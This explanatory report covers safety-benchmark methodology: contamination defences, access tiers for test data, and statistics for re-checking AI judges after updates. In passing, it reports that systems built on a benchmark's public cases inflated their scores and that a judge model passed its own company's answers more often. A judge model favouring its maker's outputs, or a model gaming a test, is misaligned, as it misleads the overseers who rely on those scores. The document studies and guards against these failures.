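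| Arrangement | Who can rerun it | Who can audit the labels | How to detect contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Anyone | Anyone | Look for memorised text, or write comparable new items |
| Public sample with a held-out set | Anyone for the sample, the team for the rest | Anyone for the sample, the team for the rest | Compare scores on the two parts |
| Access on application | Approved applicants | Approved applicants | Mark each copy, so that a leak can be traced to its source |
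| Testing by a third party | The third party | The third party and whoever supplied the data | The third party compares old items with new ones |

Full publication gives outsiders the most access and suits material that is harmless and easy to replace. But the longer the items are public, the more likely it is that new models have trained on them.

FORTRESS uses the second arrangement. Scale AI published 500 of the roughly 1,010 harmful prompts and kept the rest private to prevent contamination. The three AI judges are versions of o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also appear in the ranking. Outsiders could rerun the public prompts with other judges to see whether the order changes. However, Scale AI combines public and private prompts in one risk score for each model, so readers can't compare scores on the two sets to check whether a model had trained on the public one. Reporting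 a separate score for each set would allow this comparison without releasing any private prompts.

Under access on application, the team gives the material to people who explain why they need it and agree to conditions. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends something similar for part of a benchmark, with a random share of the items set aside at creation and released separately or to people who promise not to pass them on. Access on application lets a rival group audit labels that the team can't safely publish. But the team chooses who gets in, and it may be slow to answer its critics. A neutral body could decide instead, or the team could publish its criteria and the number of people it has refused.

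NIST launched an example of the fourth arrangement, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, organisations can submit a private dataset with a task, and developers can volunteer their models for testing. NIST runs the tests and posts every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model. AITE has a clear advantage over ordinary private testing because the developer brings the model to the data. A team that tests a commercial chatbot in the usual way sends each item to the company's servers, where the company could record it.

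AITE's first three tasks involve images of quantum devices, human genomes and public emergencies. None tests whether a chatbot behaves safely, so AITE is useful here mainly as an example of how such testing could work. A developer whose model is likely to do badly can also decline to take part. Outsiders can't tell from a common set of metrics whether the labels are right, because that depends on how carefully NIST and the data's owner have checked them.

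DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026, is closer to a safety evaluation. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either legitimate researchers or someone trying to cause harm. Scale developed it with NIST's AI testing centre, CAISSI. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) says that government experts helped to set its scope and categories. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive says that the company held the data out to avoid contamination, so that no model would have seen it before. Publishing material like this could also be risky.

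Scale tested about 30 models. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous. Their ratings of risk severity also differed considerably from the experts' ratings. The physicians in HealthBench disagreed with one another on more than a fifth of cases. If Scale's chemists were similarly divided, their disagreement would explain part of the gap between models and experts. Scale could let outsiders check this by publishing how closely its raters agreed, without revealing any of the questions.

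### Canary strings, encrypted files and score comparisons

A *canary string* is a unique piece of text that a team puts in its test files. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any file that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the files.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same marker string in its public repository and its unpublished items. Its software searches a model's output for the string and then for near matches, in case the model has dropped or changed a character. If a model reproduces the string and its developer never had access to the repository, the unpublished items must have leaked. That lack of access would be hard to establish, since anyone can copy a public repository. Using a different string for each part would avoid the problem.

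Canary strings depend on cooperation. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that they don't stop a developer who wants to train on a test. They are also lost when someone copies a question into a forum post without the string. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have trained on the items. Many teams don't include a string at all. *Excess Separability* reports that four widely used benchmarks, including MMLU, have none.

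Encryption can also keep test data from being collected for training by accident. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jacovi and others titled "Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text". A team can encrypt its answer file and print the password in the instructions. Software that gathers web pages for training then collects only unreadable characters, while a person can open the file in seconds. The protection ends as soon as someone posts a decrypted copy. An agent that can browse the web and run programs could also follow the instructions, so it still needs to be isolated during a test.

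*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) offers an alternative that still works if a marker is lost. An AI model rewords the questions, leaving a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words, and a model that trains on them picks up the pattern. Researchers trained small models on reworded tests and found that the pattern grew stronger as they added more copies to the training data. The method may work less well for safety tests, because rewording a jailbreak can stop it from working.

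Without a marker, contamination is hard to detect. The method that exposed ERNIE needs a base model, and companies usually give outsiders only the finished chatbot. Other methods examine a model's internal activity. *Excess Separability* cites one that scored 54.0 after the model had seen a text once and 51.9 after it had seen the text twice, where 50 is guessing. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) tested statistical methods on small open models and does not claim to detect contamination when only the answers have leaked.

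Comparing scores on public and held-out items is simpler and works on any model. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark with 30% of its cases public, tested this method with two systems built to exploit the public cases. One was Gemini 3.5 Flash with the public cases and the experts' recommendations added to its prompt. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly lower on the private ones. None of the models being evaluated showed that pattern. In *GIM* (2026), a test of ability, the public and private scores of 47 model configurations had a correlation of about 0.97, and none did suspiciously well on the public part.

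The comparison needs a random split, because otherwise one part may be harder, and it needs many items. Suppose a test has 500 public and 510 held-out prompts, and a model fails about 20% of each. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 5 percentage points, so nobody could prove that a developer had gained 3 points from the public prompts. The method also misses anything that affects both parts equally. A model that recognises the style of the test will behave well on both parts, and so will one that has trained on a leaked copy of both.

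### Published labels and future judges

Publishing labels can make a judge look more reliable than it is. If a team publishes an anchor set and the company behind the judge later trains on it, the new judge can recall some labels instead of assessing the outputs.

The effect is easy to calculate. Say the old judge caught 85% of unsafe outputs. The new one catches only 75% of outputs it has never seen, but it has memorised the correct labels for 40% of the unsafe outputs in the anchor set. On that set its apparent sensitivity is:

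0.40 + (0.60 × 0.75) = 0.85

The old and new judges score the same on the anchor set, but the new judge misses 25 of every 100 new unsafe outputs, while the old one missed 15. A team that uses the anchor set to decide whether an update is safe to adopt would adopt the new judge. The evidence that this could happen is indirect, since NOHARM's two systems gave medical recommendations and did not judge other models' answers. But their results show how strongly access to expert answers can raise a score on the published cases alone.

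Keeping all the labels private would prevent this, but outsiders could no longer audit the labels or re-validate the judge. Publishing part of the labels and holding back a comparable part keeps most of both benefits. Outsiders can test any new judge on the public part, and the team can run the same judge on the private part. A judge that scores much better on the public part has probably been exposed to the public labels. If the team split the labels at random and outsiders find that 5% of the public ones are wrong, roughly 5% of the private ones are probably wrong too.

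Both inferences fail if the parts differ. The team should split each group of outputs separately, so that each part has the same mix of models, safe and unsafe outputs, and easy and disputed cases. It should keep all answers to the same item in one part, because a judge that has memorised a label for one answer may apply it to a similar one. The same raters should label both parts, using the same version of the rubric.

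The fewer unsafe outputs there are, the larger the gap between the public and private results must be to rule out chance. If each part has 100, and a judge catches 85 of the public ones and 75 of the private ones, the gap is 10 points with a margin of error of about 11, so it could be due to chance. With 300 in each part, the margin falls to about 6 points and the same gap would be convincing. For a fixed number of labels, an even split makes the comparison most precise. A team with very few unsafe outputs can still hold some back, but it will detect only a judge that has memorised most of the public part.

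Held-out labels remain useful for more tests than held-out prompts do. To test a judge, the team sends it the output and the rubric but not the human label, so a company that records everything it receives still has to guess what the clinicians decided. Recording a harmful prompt helps the company more, because it already knows that its chatbot should refuse.

### Three tiers of access at NeurIPS

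In 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed to NeurIPS that the strength of a paper's claim should depend on who can see the material behind it. In the *public* tier, anyone can get what they need to rerun the evaluation, and the authors can make their claim in full. In the *controlled* tier, a confidential panel or approved auditors see the material, readers get a summary, and the claim counts as strong but qualified. In the *restricted* tier, nobody outside sees the material, even in confidence. The authors may mention the result as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

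The reasoning is that a claim deserves more confidence when more people have had a chance to find mistakes in it. To show how the controlled tier would work, Vishwarupe and colleagues invent a paper reporting that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts about weapons. The panel accepts the claim but points out that the judge disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a sample of 200, and that the result didn't allow for this. Readers would learn about the weakness in the scoring without seeing the prompts.

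The rule is less convincing for warnings. A team might have secret evidence that a model exceeds a danger threshold, and the restricted tier would prevent it from making that claim too. It would be reasonable to require less evidence for a warning than for a reassurance, because a mistaken warning may delay a product but a mistaken reassurance may lead to the release of a dangerous one. However, a company could also use unverifiable warnings against a competitor.

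Authors might call ordinary material dangerous to place it in a less open tier. Vishwarupe and colleagues would have reviewers check the authors' reasons, let the panel move material to a more open tier, and reject papers that claim secrecy in bad faith. Authors have less reason to abuse the restricted tier, because choosing it means losing their strongest claims. The controlled tier is easier to abuse, since authors lose little by moving material there from the public tier. There would be no panel in the first year, so reviewers could assess the authors' reasons but would have no secure way to examine the material.

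The burden on reviewers is a more serious difficulty. Most authors would need only minutes to confirm that the rules don't apply to them, and the rest might need several hours, but the panel would spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper. The pilot would therefore cover at most five papers a year. Fifty papers would take 2,000 to 3,000 hours. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest sending some cases to a single expert or to partner organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. They also want to exclude reviewers who have recent funding from the leading AI companies or recent ties to the authors. These exclusions are sensible, but they shrink an already small pool of experts.

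Every additional reader also increases the chance of a leak. Panel members would sign confidentiality agreements and read the material in a secure environment that logs their access and doesn't allow local copies. Medical ethics boards and people who handle reports of software flaws already work with sensitive material under similar rules. A log can help identify who leaked a file, but it can't make the file secret again. The proposal therefore allows authors to withhold the most dangerous material entirely, although this weakens their claim.

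The panel reviews a paper only once, a limitation that the objections don't cover. Its confidentiality agreements would end when the paper is published or rejected, but the judge may change six months later. Unless the authors also arrange lasting access for an auditor, the paper will keep its "Confidentially Reviewed" label even when nobody outside the team can check whether the scoring still works.

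## Re-checking the AI judge after an update

A chatbot gives 1,600 answers in a safety test, and 300 of them (18.75%) are unsafe. The AI judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, so it flags 255 of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 65 of the 1,300 safe ones. The team reports that 20% of the answers are unsafe. The judge's provider then releases a new version with a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.98. The new version flags 231 of the unsafe answers and 26 of the safe ones, so the reported rate falls by a fifth, to about 16%, even though the chatbot's answers are the same.

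The new judge is right about 94.1% of the answers overall, compared with 93.1% for the old one, because most answers are safe and the new judge raises fewer false alarms. A team that checked only overall accuracy would approve the update, even though the new judge misses 69 unsafe answers, up from 45 with the old one.

### Correcting the reported rate

A judge flags two kinds of answer: unsafe ones that it catches and safe ones that it gets wrong. The rate it reports is therefore:

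reported rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity))

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old judge, this is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.80 = 18.75%. For the new one, it is 0.1406 / 0.75, which is also 18.75%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

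The correction works only with the current judge's error rates. If the team put the old sensitivity and specificity into the formula with the new judge's 16.1%, it would get 13.8%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Li points out that earlier work on correcting for imperfect judges treats their error rates as constant.

The formula's corrected rate becomes unreliable when the judge can barely tell unsafe answers from safe ones. The denominator measures how well the judge tells them apart. When the denominator is 0.80, an error of 1 percentage point in the reported rate becomes 1.25 points in the corrected rate, but at 0.10 it becomes 10 points. At zero, the judge flags safe answers as often as unsafe ones, so its scores contain no information about the true rate.

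When a chatbot is very safe, a small error in the judge's assumed specificity can greatly distort the corrected rate. If only 1% of answers are unsafe, the old judge flags 5.8%, and most of those are false alarms. If its specificity is really 0.94 but the team believes it is 0.95, the corrected rate is 2.2%, more than double the true rate. The corrected rate is negative whenever the judge flags a smaller share of answers than the assumed false-alarm rate.

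The formula also can't identify which answers are unsafe. The team can use it to estimate that about 69 of the 1,343 answers the new judge passed are unsafe, but someone still has to find them.

### How many labelled outputs the check needs

In the example, the team knew both judges' error rates exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from outputs that people have labelled, and small samples often miss a change of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.77, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of unsafe outputs for each judge is:

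(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.77 × 0.23) / (0.85 − 0.77)² ≈ 370

This applies if the two judges score different outputs. If each judge scored 100 unsafe outputs, the team would miss the fall about seven times in ten.

Giving both judges the same outputs usually requires fewer labels, because the outputs on which they agree don't affect the difference in their sensitivities. Suppose that of every 100 unsafe outputs, both judges catch 75, only the old one catches 10, only the new one catches 2, and both miss 13. Their sensitivities are still 0.85 and 0.77, but the team now needs about 145 unsafe outputs in total. If the judges' errors were unrelated, it would need about 380, as many as each judge would need with separate sets, but it would label only one set. Two versions of the same model probably share many errors, so the team is likely to need fewer than 380.

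At the 18.75% rate in the example, people would have to label about 770 random outputs to find even 145 unsafe ones. Safe outputs are easier to find, but detecting the rise in specificity from 0.95 to 0.98 would take about 590 safe outputs per judge if the judges scored different outputs.

### Watching the judge with an anchor set

A one-off comparison is enough when a team uses a dated snapshot of the judge and chooses when to replace it. Some teams score live conversations every day through a service that the provider can change without notice. For them, Li designed a continuous check:

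1. People label the anchors before monitoring starts, and nobody changes the outputs or the labels afterwards.
2. The original judge scores every anchor, and the team records the average gap between its scores and the human ones. The gap doesn't have to be zero.
3. During monitoring, the software regularly picks an anchor at random and sends it to the current judge.
4. A running test checks whether the gap has moved away from the recorded average.
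5. A rule compares this test with the ordinary monitor of the product's scores and decides whether the product or the judge has changed.

The anchors contain only old outputs, so changes in the product's quality don't affect them. If the gap changes, the judge must have changed.

The running test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and, before each anchor score, bets that the gap has moved in a particular direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the gambler can't profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 100 through fair bets is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. Li's main experiment has ten gamblers, one for each direction (stricter or more lenient) on each of five scoring criteria. An alarm sounds when any of them reaches 100 dollars, which limits the total risk of a false alarm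 to 10%.

The software rescales the gap to run from 0 to 1. After each anchor, it multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ × (baseline gap − new gap), where λ is the size of the bet. This version bets on a stricter judge. If the new gap is always 0.1 below the baseline and λ is 1, the money grows by 10% each time and passes 100 dollars after 49 anchors. Real scores vary, so reaching 100 dollars normally takes longer.

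An ordinary significance test doesn't offer this protection if a team repeats it after every observation. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance grows with repetition. Li ran the usual version, which retests a rolling window of recent scores, on data with no change. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs, compared with 3% for the betting test. An older method called Page–Hinkley kept false alarms to 8% after calibration, but it detected a switch to a slightly more lenient judge in only 8% of runs.

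A judge that becomes stricter makes the product look worse, and the product alarm may go off before the gap on the anchors is large enough to notice. Li's final rule therefore adds a waiting period of a set number of items after the product alarm. If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm or during the waiting period, the rule attributes the change to the judge. If the anchor alarm has not gone off by the end of the period, the rule attributes the change to the product.

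#### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of AI answers that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Each run had 1,200 items. After item 300, Li imitated a silent version change by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher marks on most criteria. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 items, or about 100 anchor scores. With 50 anchors and one score for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs.

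The method never attributed this change to the product, partly because the product monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. To test the harder case of a stricter judge, Li kept the same model and told it to save the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. With a waiting period of 300 items, the rule attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and to the product in the other 10. With a period of 50 items, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 runs.

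In half of those 120 runs, the product had also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the right verdict in those runs too, because nobody can trust the product alarm until the team has checked the new judge. This is reasonable, but the team can't use the method to find out whether a real safety problem started at the same time.

The results were similar on a second dataset, which contains ratings of summaries. The method detected 50 of 60 version changes and correctly attributed all 120 runs with a stricter prompt. Neither dataset contains safety labels. Unsafe outputs are rarer than mediocre summaries, so a safety team may need to use more anchors or wait longer.

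The anchors can also miss some changes. Li combines all topics in one test, so a judge that changed only on questions about self-harm might not move the average enough for the test to detect it. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out too, so a safety team should test the safe and unsafe anchors separately. The labels can go out of date if people's standards change. Some anchors may also have to stay private so that the judge's provider can't train on them.

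### Three ways an upgrade can go wrong

Zhang and Yang (2026) argue in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that how a team should respond to a change in its judge depends on the kind of change. They gave the old and new versions of three open-weight models 348 machine-learning research proposals that human reviewers had already rated for soundness.

They describe a judge's score as g(w·z + b). Here z is the judge's assessment of a proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is how much each criterion counts, b is the judge's general leniency, and g converts the result into a mark. An upgrade can change any of these:

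| Upgrade | What changed | Kind of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Marks rose by about 0.3 standard deviations | Shifted scale (b) | Recalibrate |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Weak proposals got lower marks and strong ones got higher marks | Changed order (w) | Rescore everything or keep the old judge |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of marks fell on one value | Lost resolution (g) | Don't use the new judge |

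If every mark has moved by the same amount, the team can subtract the difference. This doesn't work for Gemma, because two proposals that used to get the same mark can now get different ones. Most of the change doesn't show in the average. Across the larger set of proposals, the new Gemma was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter, and the confidence interval included zero. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

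Mistral's average mark also rose, and a team that looked only at the average might have recalibrated the judge without noticing that it now gave nearly the same mark to every proposal. The new version still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed when it had to turn its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in marks. The same model also gave useful marks when it reviewed code, so a judge can fail on one test and work on another.

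59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed between Mistral's two versions. Some of that was noise, since 38% of the top group changed when Zhang and Yang ran the old version twice. They also checked whether the new versions of Qwen and Gemma scored proposals differently because of greater subject knowledge. Giving both versions the same background facts hardly narrowed the gap, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. A team therefore can't expect to fix a judge by adding background information to its prompt.

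#### The 200-call audit

Zhang and Yang propose a short audit before a team adopts a new judge. It takes about 200 calls to the judges on anchors that include both clearly sound and clearly flawed proposals, and it asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half of the marks fall on one value, or does the new judge barely separate sound proposals from flawed ones? If so, don't use it.
2. Do the old and new judges rank the proposals less consistently than each judge does when it runs twice? If so, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
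3. Do the judges disagree about whether to accept more than 10% of the proposals? If so, recalibrate.

They chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested them on two more pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's Pro model was more lenient than its Flash model, so a newer or stronger judge isn't always harsher. The audit recommended recalibration in both cases. For the GPT pair, the anchors correctly indicated a problem but understated its size. The judges disagreed on 12.5% of the anchors but on 33% of a larger set of 220 proposals, which recalibration reduced to 19%.

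The second question is harder to apply than it looks. Zhang and Yang treat Qwen as a case for recalibration, but the rank agreement between its two versions was 0.61, lower than each version's agreement with itself (about 0.7). Under a strict reading of the rule, Qwen's ranking of the proposals had changed too. Adjusting the scale also removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' marks had changed. Recalibration can correct the average mark, but a team that uses the marks to pick out particular cases should rescore instead.

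The proposals were marked on a scale, but many safety judges only pass or fail an output. The first trigger makes little sense for these judges, because even a perfect one would give 93% of answers the same verdict if the chatbot were safe 93% of the time. A safety team should instead check that the judge flags unsafe anchors much more often than safe ones. The difference between those two rates is the denominator of the correction formula. A shifted scale leads to fewer false alarms and more missed failures, or the reverse, as in the example of the 1,600 answers, while a changed order leads to disagreements in both directions.

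The 200 calls and the 370 labelled outputs in the earlier calculation differ because the faults differ in size. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 well-chosen anchors were enough to diagnose a judge that was working normally, and Mistral's collapse was also easy to see. A fall in sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.77 is much harder to detect, and a judge with that fault could pass the short audit.

### When the outputs change and the judge doesn't

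Even if the judge stays the same, it can stop agreeing with people when the outputs it scores change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this judge drift in *PromptOps*, although Li uses the term for a change in the judge itself. They used shopping-chatbot conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Software compared the judge's scores with the human ratings and rewrote the judge's prompt at set points.

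In one experiment, the mix of human ratings changed suddenly after conversation turn 214. The software updated the judge's prompt at turn 163 and not again until turn 265, so the judge stayed the same in between. Even so, on the type of data reported in most detail, its average error rose in 10 of the 12 set-ups. In one, it rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points, and after two more rounds of tuning it was still 0.52.

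The original, untuned prompt doesn't seem to have suffered in the same way. Kleinkop and colleagues report improvements over that prompt which imply that its error fell slightly after turn 214. The tuned prompts were probably fitted too closely to the earlier conversations, although the experiment can't confirm this. Recalibrating a judge on last year's outputs may therefore make it less reliable on this year's.

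This is only indirect evidence about chatbot updates, because the experiment changed the mix of ratings and didn't introduce a new chatbot. It also gave the software accurate human ratings immediately, which a real team would rarely have. But the VERA-MH study found something similar with actual chatbots. The same judge agreed with clinicians much less on Gemini 3's conversations than on GPT-4o's.

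Li's anchors can't detect this problem because they never include new outputs, so each new model under test needs some fresh labels.

A practical way to collect them is to label a random sample of the new model's outputs that the judge flagged and another of those it passed. The true rate is then:

true rate = (share flagged × proportion of those that are unsafe) + (share passed × proportion of those that are unsafe)

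In the opening example, the new judge flagged 16.1% of the answers, and 90% of those were unsafe. It passed the other 83.9%, of which 5.1% were unsafe. Together, the two groups again give an overall unsafe rate of 18.75%. If the team labels 100 answers from each group, its estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with about 5 points for 200 answers chosen without the judge's help. This method avoids dividing by a small number, and it doesn't depend on the judge making the same errors as it did with an older chatbot.

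### Judges from the same company as the model under test

A judge may also favour answers from its own company's model, and an update to either could change the score. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models answer. An answer was safe if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and unsafe if it gave confident advice as if nothing were missing. Four judges, one from each model's provider, then scored the same saved answers.

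| Model under test | Unsafe rate, GPT-5.5 as judge | Unsafe rate, judges from the other three providers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

When GPT-5.5 judged its own answers, it ranked second. With judges from other companies, its unsafe rate more than doubled and it fell to third. The judges passed between 90% and 94% of Opus's answers, but between 64% and 86% of GPT-5.5's. Checking the judge only on Opus's answers would not have revealed how much the judges disagreed about GPT-5.5.

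GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models, so favouritism can't explain all of the difference. After allowing for that leniency, Afrasyab estimates that GPT-5.5 passed its own answers about 10 percentage points more often than expected, though with only 50 conversations this could be due to chance. A test across all four companies compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings. It gave a p-value of 0.04, or 1 in 24, the lowest it could have produced. The evidence points towards a same-company effect, but with one model per company it can't show whether judges favour answers from their own company or answers in a familiar style.

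Using only judges from other companies means that each model faces a different group of three, and one group may be stricter than another. Afrasyab therefore treats the right-hand column as a check on the first result, not as a new ranking.

Human labels are a better standard, and all four judges did worse against them. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. At least two of the three considered 23 answers unsafe. GPT-5.5 flagged 7 of those and Grok flagged 13. Using more judges didn't solve the problem. All four passed 31 of the answers, and the stricter clinician considered 8 of those unsafe.

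Several problems limit how far these numbers can be trusted. The two clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 answers, and Afrasyab's company funded the study. Some of the shortened messages could still be answered safely, so a confident answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

The labels also show that the correction formula can do little for a weak judge when there are few labels. GPT-5.5 flagged 16% of the 50 answers, while the human majority considered 46% unsafe. It flagged 7 of the 23 answers the majority considered unsafe, a sensitivity of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 51%. The formula would put the unsafe rate at 26% if the true sensitivity were 51%, and at over 100% if it were 16%.

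### Keep, recalibrate, rescore or reject

Before a team looks at a new judge's results, it should decide how many missed failures it can accept and what it will use the score for. It should then run the old and new judges on the same labelled outputs, at least twice each, while the old one is still available. If the provider has already withdrawn the old judge, the team can use its saved scores. The decision then goes in this order:

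1. **Reject** the new judge if it misses more unsafe outputs than the team can accept, or if it barely separates unsafe outputs from safe ones.
2. **Keep** the existing procedure and adopt the new judge if the two versions disagree no more than two runs of the same judge, and the labels rule out an unacceptable fall in sensitivity.
3. **Recalibrate** if the new judge is consistently stricter or more lenient and the team needs only an overall rate.
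4. **Rescore everything** if the disagreements run in both directions or cluster in particular topics, or if the team needs to compare individual outputs.

A test on a small set of anchors will often find no significant difference even when the judges differ, so that result alone doesn't justify keeping the procedure. Suppose a team has 300 unsafe outputs and the two judges disagree on 12% of them. The margin of error on the change in sensitivity is about 4 percentage points. If the team observes a fall of 1 point, the real fall could be as large as 5, and the team has to decide whether that would be acceptable.

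For a pass-or-fail judge, recalibration can mean using the correction formula with the new judge's own error rates. A team can also change the judge's prompt, but this creates a new judge, which the team needs to test again on labels it didn't use for tuning. Prompt changes can have unpredictable effects. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) found that stricter instructions about the form of the output helped two small models extract information correctly, but adding general rules to one model's prompt reduced its passes on a test of citing sources from 26 out of 30 to 9. These models were answering questions, not judging, but a new judge prompt could likewise improve judging on one part of a rubric and worsen it on another.

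Rescoring has to cover the saved outputs of every model version in the comparison, so that all the scores come from the same judge. It needs no new human labels and usually costs much less than generating the outputs again, but the scores are only as accurate as the new judge.

A team that rejects the new judge can keep using the old snapshot until the provider withdraws it. After that it needs a replacement, and switching to a different family of models may be more disruptive than the upgrade would have been. When Zhang and Yang compared judges from different families, between 40% and 77% of the top-rated proposals changed. An open-weight replacement would at least be less likely to change without notice.

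If the chatbot and the judge have both changed, the team should score the new chatbot's outputs with both judges and the old chatbot's saved outputs with the new judge. It can then compare the two judges on the same outputs, and the two chatbots using the same judge.

Whether the team should adopt the new judge depends on what it uses the judge for. If it only wants to know how often the chatbot fails, it can adopt the new judge and correct the failure rate from 16% to 18.75%. If it uses the judge to find unsafe answers before a launch, it should reject the update, because the new judge would miss 24 more unsafe answers among the 1,600 than the old one.

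## Comparing safety scores across versions and between models

Suppose a company reports that its old chatbot failed 12% of a set of harmful prompts and its new one fails 9%. The comparison is fair if both chatbots answered the same prompts in the same harness, and the same judge applied the same rubric to the answers. If the prompts, harness, judge or rubric changed, the company needs a *bridge*, a measurement of how much that change alone affects the score.

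If the judge or the rubric has changed, the team can rescore the old chatbot's saved outputs. If the harness has changed, the team should run both chatbots in the new harness, because a change of harness can raise one model's score and lower another's, as Gringras found with his scaffolds. Scores are harder to compare if the test items have changed. Even if only the chatbot has changed, chance may explain part of the 3-point gap.

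### Pairing the items

Suppose the test has 500 prompts, with these results:

| | New chatbot passes | New chatbot fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot passes | 420 | 20 | 440 |
| Old chatbot fails | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

A reader who knows only the two averages has to treat them as independent measurements. The standard error of a failure rate p on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.45 points for the old chatbot and 1.28 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is √(1.45² + 1.28²) = 1.9 points. The 3-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

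With item-level data, the reader can compare the chatbots prompt by prompt. Each prompt counts as +1 if only the old chatbot failed it, −1 if only the new one did, and 0 otherwise. The average is (35 − 20)/500 = 0.03, the same 3 points, but the standard error is now:

√((55/500 − 0.03²)/500) = 0.0148, or about 1.5 points

That makes z about 2.0. Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both chatbots. If the test happens to contain many of those, both scores get worse and the difference hardly changes. The result is still borderline, since an exact test on the 55 prompts where the chatbots differed gives a p-value of about 0.06.

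The evidence could also be much stronger with the same two averages. If all 45 of the new chatbot's failures were among the old one's 60, the standard error would be under 0.8 points and z would be 3.9.

With item-level data, readers can also find the 20 prompts that the old chatbot handled safely and the new one doesn't. If the 35 repaired failures were insults and the 20 new ones concern suicide, the update may have made the chatbot more dangerous. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks with about 5,000 items in total. They found 41 pairs of models that could not be distinguished by a 40-item test on any benchmark, though these pairs differed on a median of 1,052 items.

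A team that can't publish its items can still publish what a paired comparison needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the correlation between two models' item scores along with each model's standard error (SE):

paired SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

The correlation in the example is 0.42, which gives the same 1.5 points. But each correlation applies to only one pair of models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that giving each model a single error bar will not generally work for every comparison on a leaderboard. A leaderboard of 30 models has 435 pairs, and if all 30 were equally safe, about 22 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Abbas and colleagues therefore warn against reading small gaps between averages as a ranking.

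### Related items and repeated answers

These calculations assume that the 500 prompts are independent. Many safety tests break this assumption by wording one request in several ways. C-SafeQA, for example, disguises each plain query in up to 21 ways. A chatbot that mishandles one version will probably mishandle others, so each extra version adds less information than a new query would.

Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each group of related items as the independent unit. Miller compared them with ordinary standard errors on real results. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

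Suppose the 500 prompts consist of 100 situations, each worded in five ways. If the differences between the chatbots have a correlation of 0.3 within a situation, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. The paired standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.2 points and z falls to 1.4. The release therefore has to record which prompts describe the same situation. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can then make paired and clustered comparisons from the table of items.

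A test with few questions can miss a large change in safety. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests and calculated that the smallest change he could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the models. Halving that minimum takes four times as many independent questions. Most of the noise in his comparisons came from the models' randomness, so a better judge would have helped very little.

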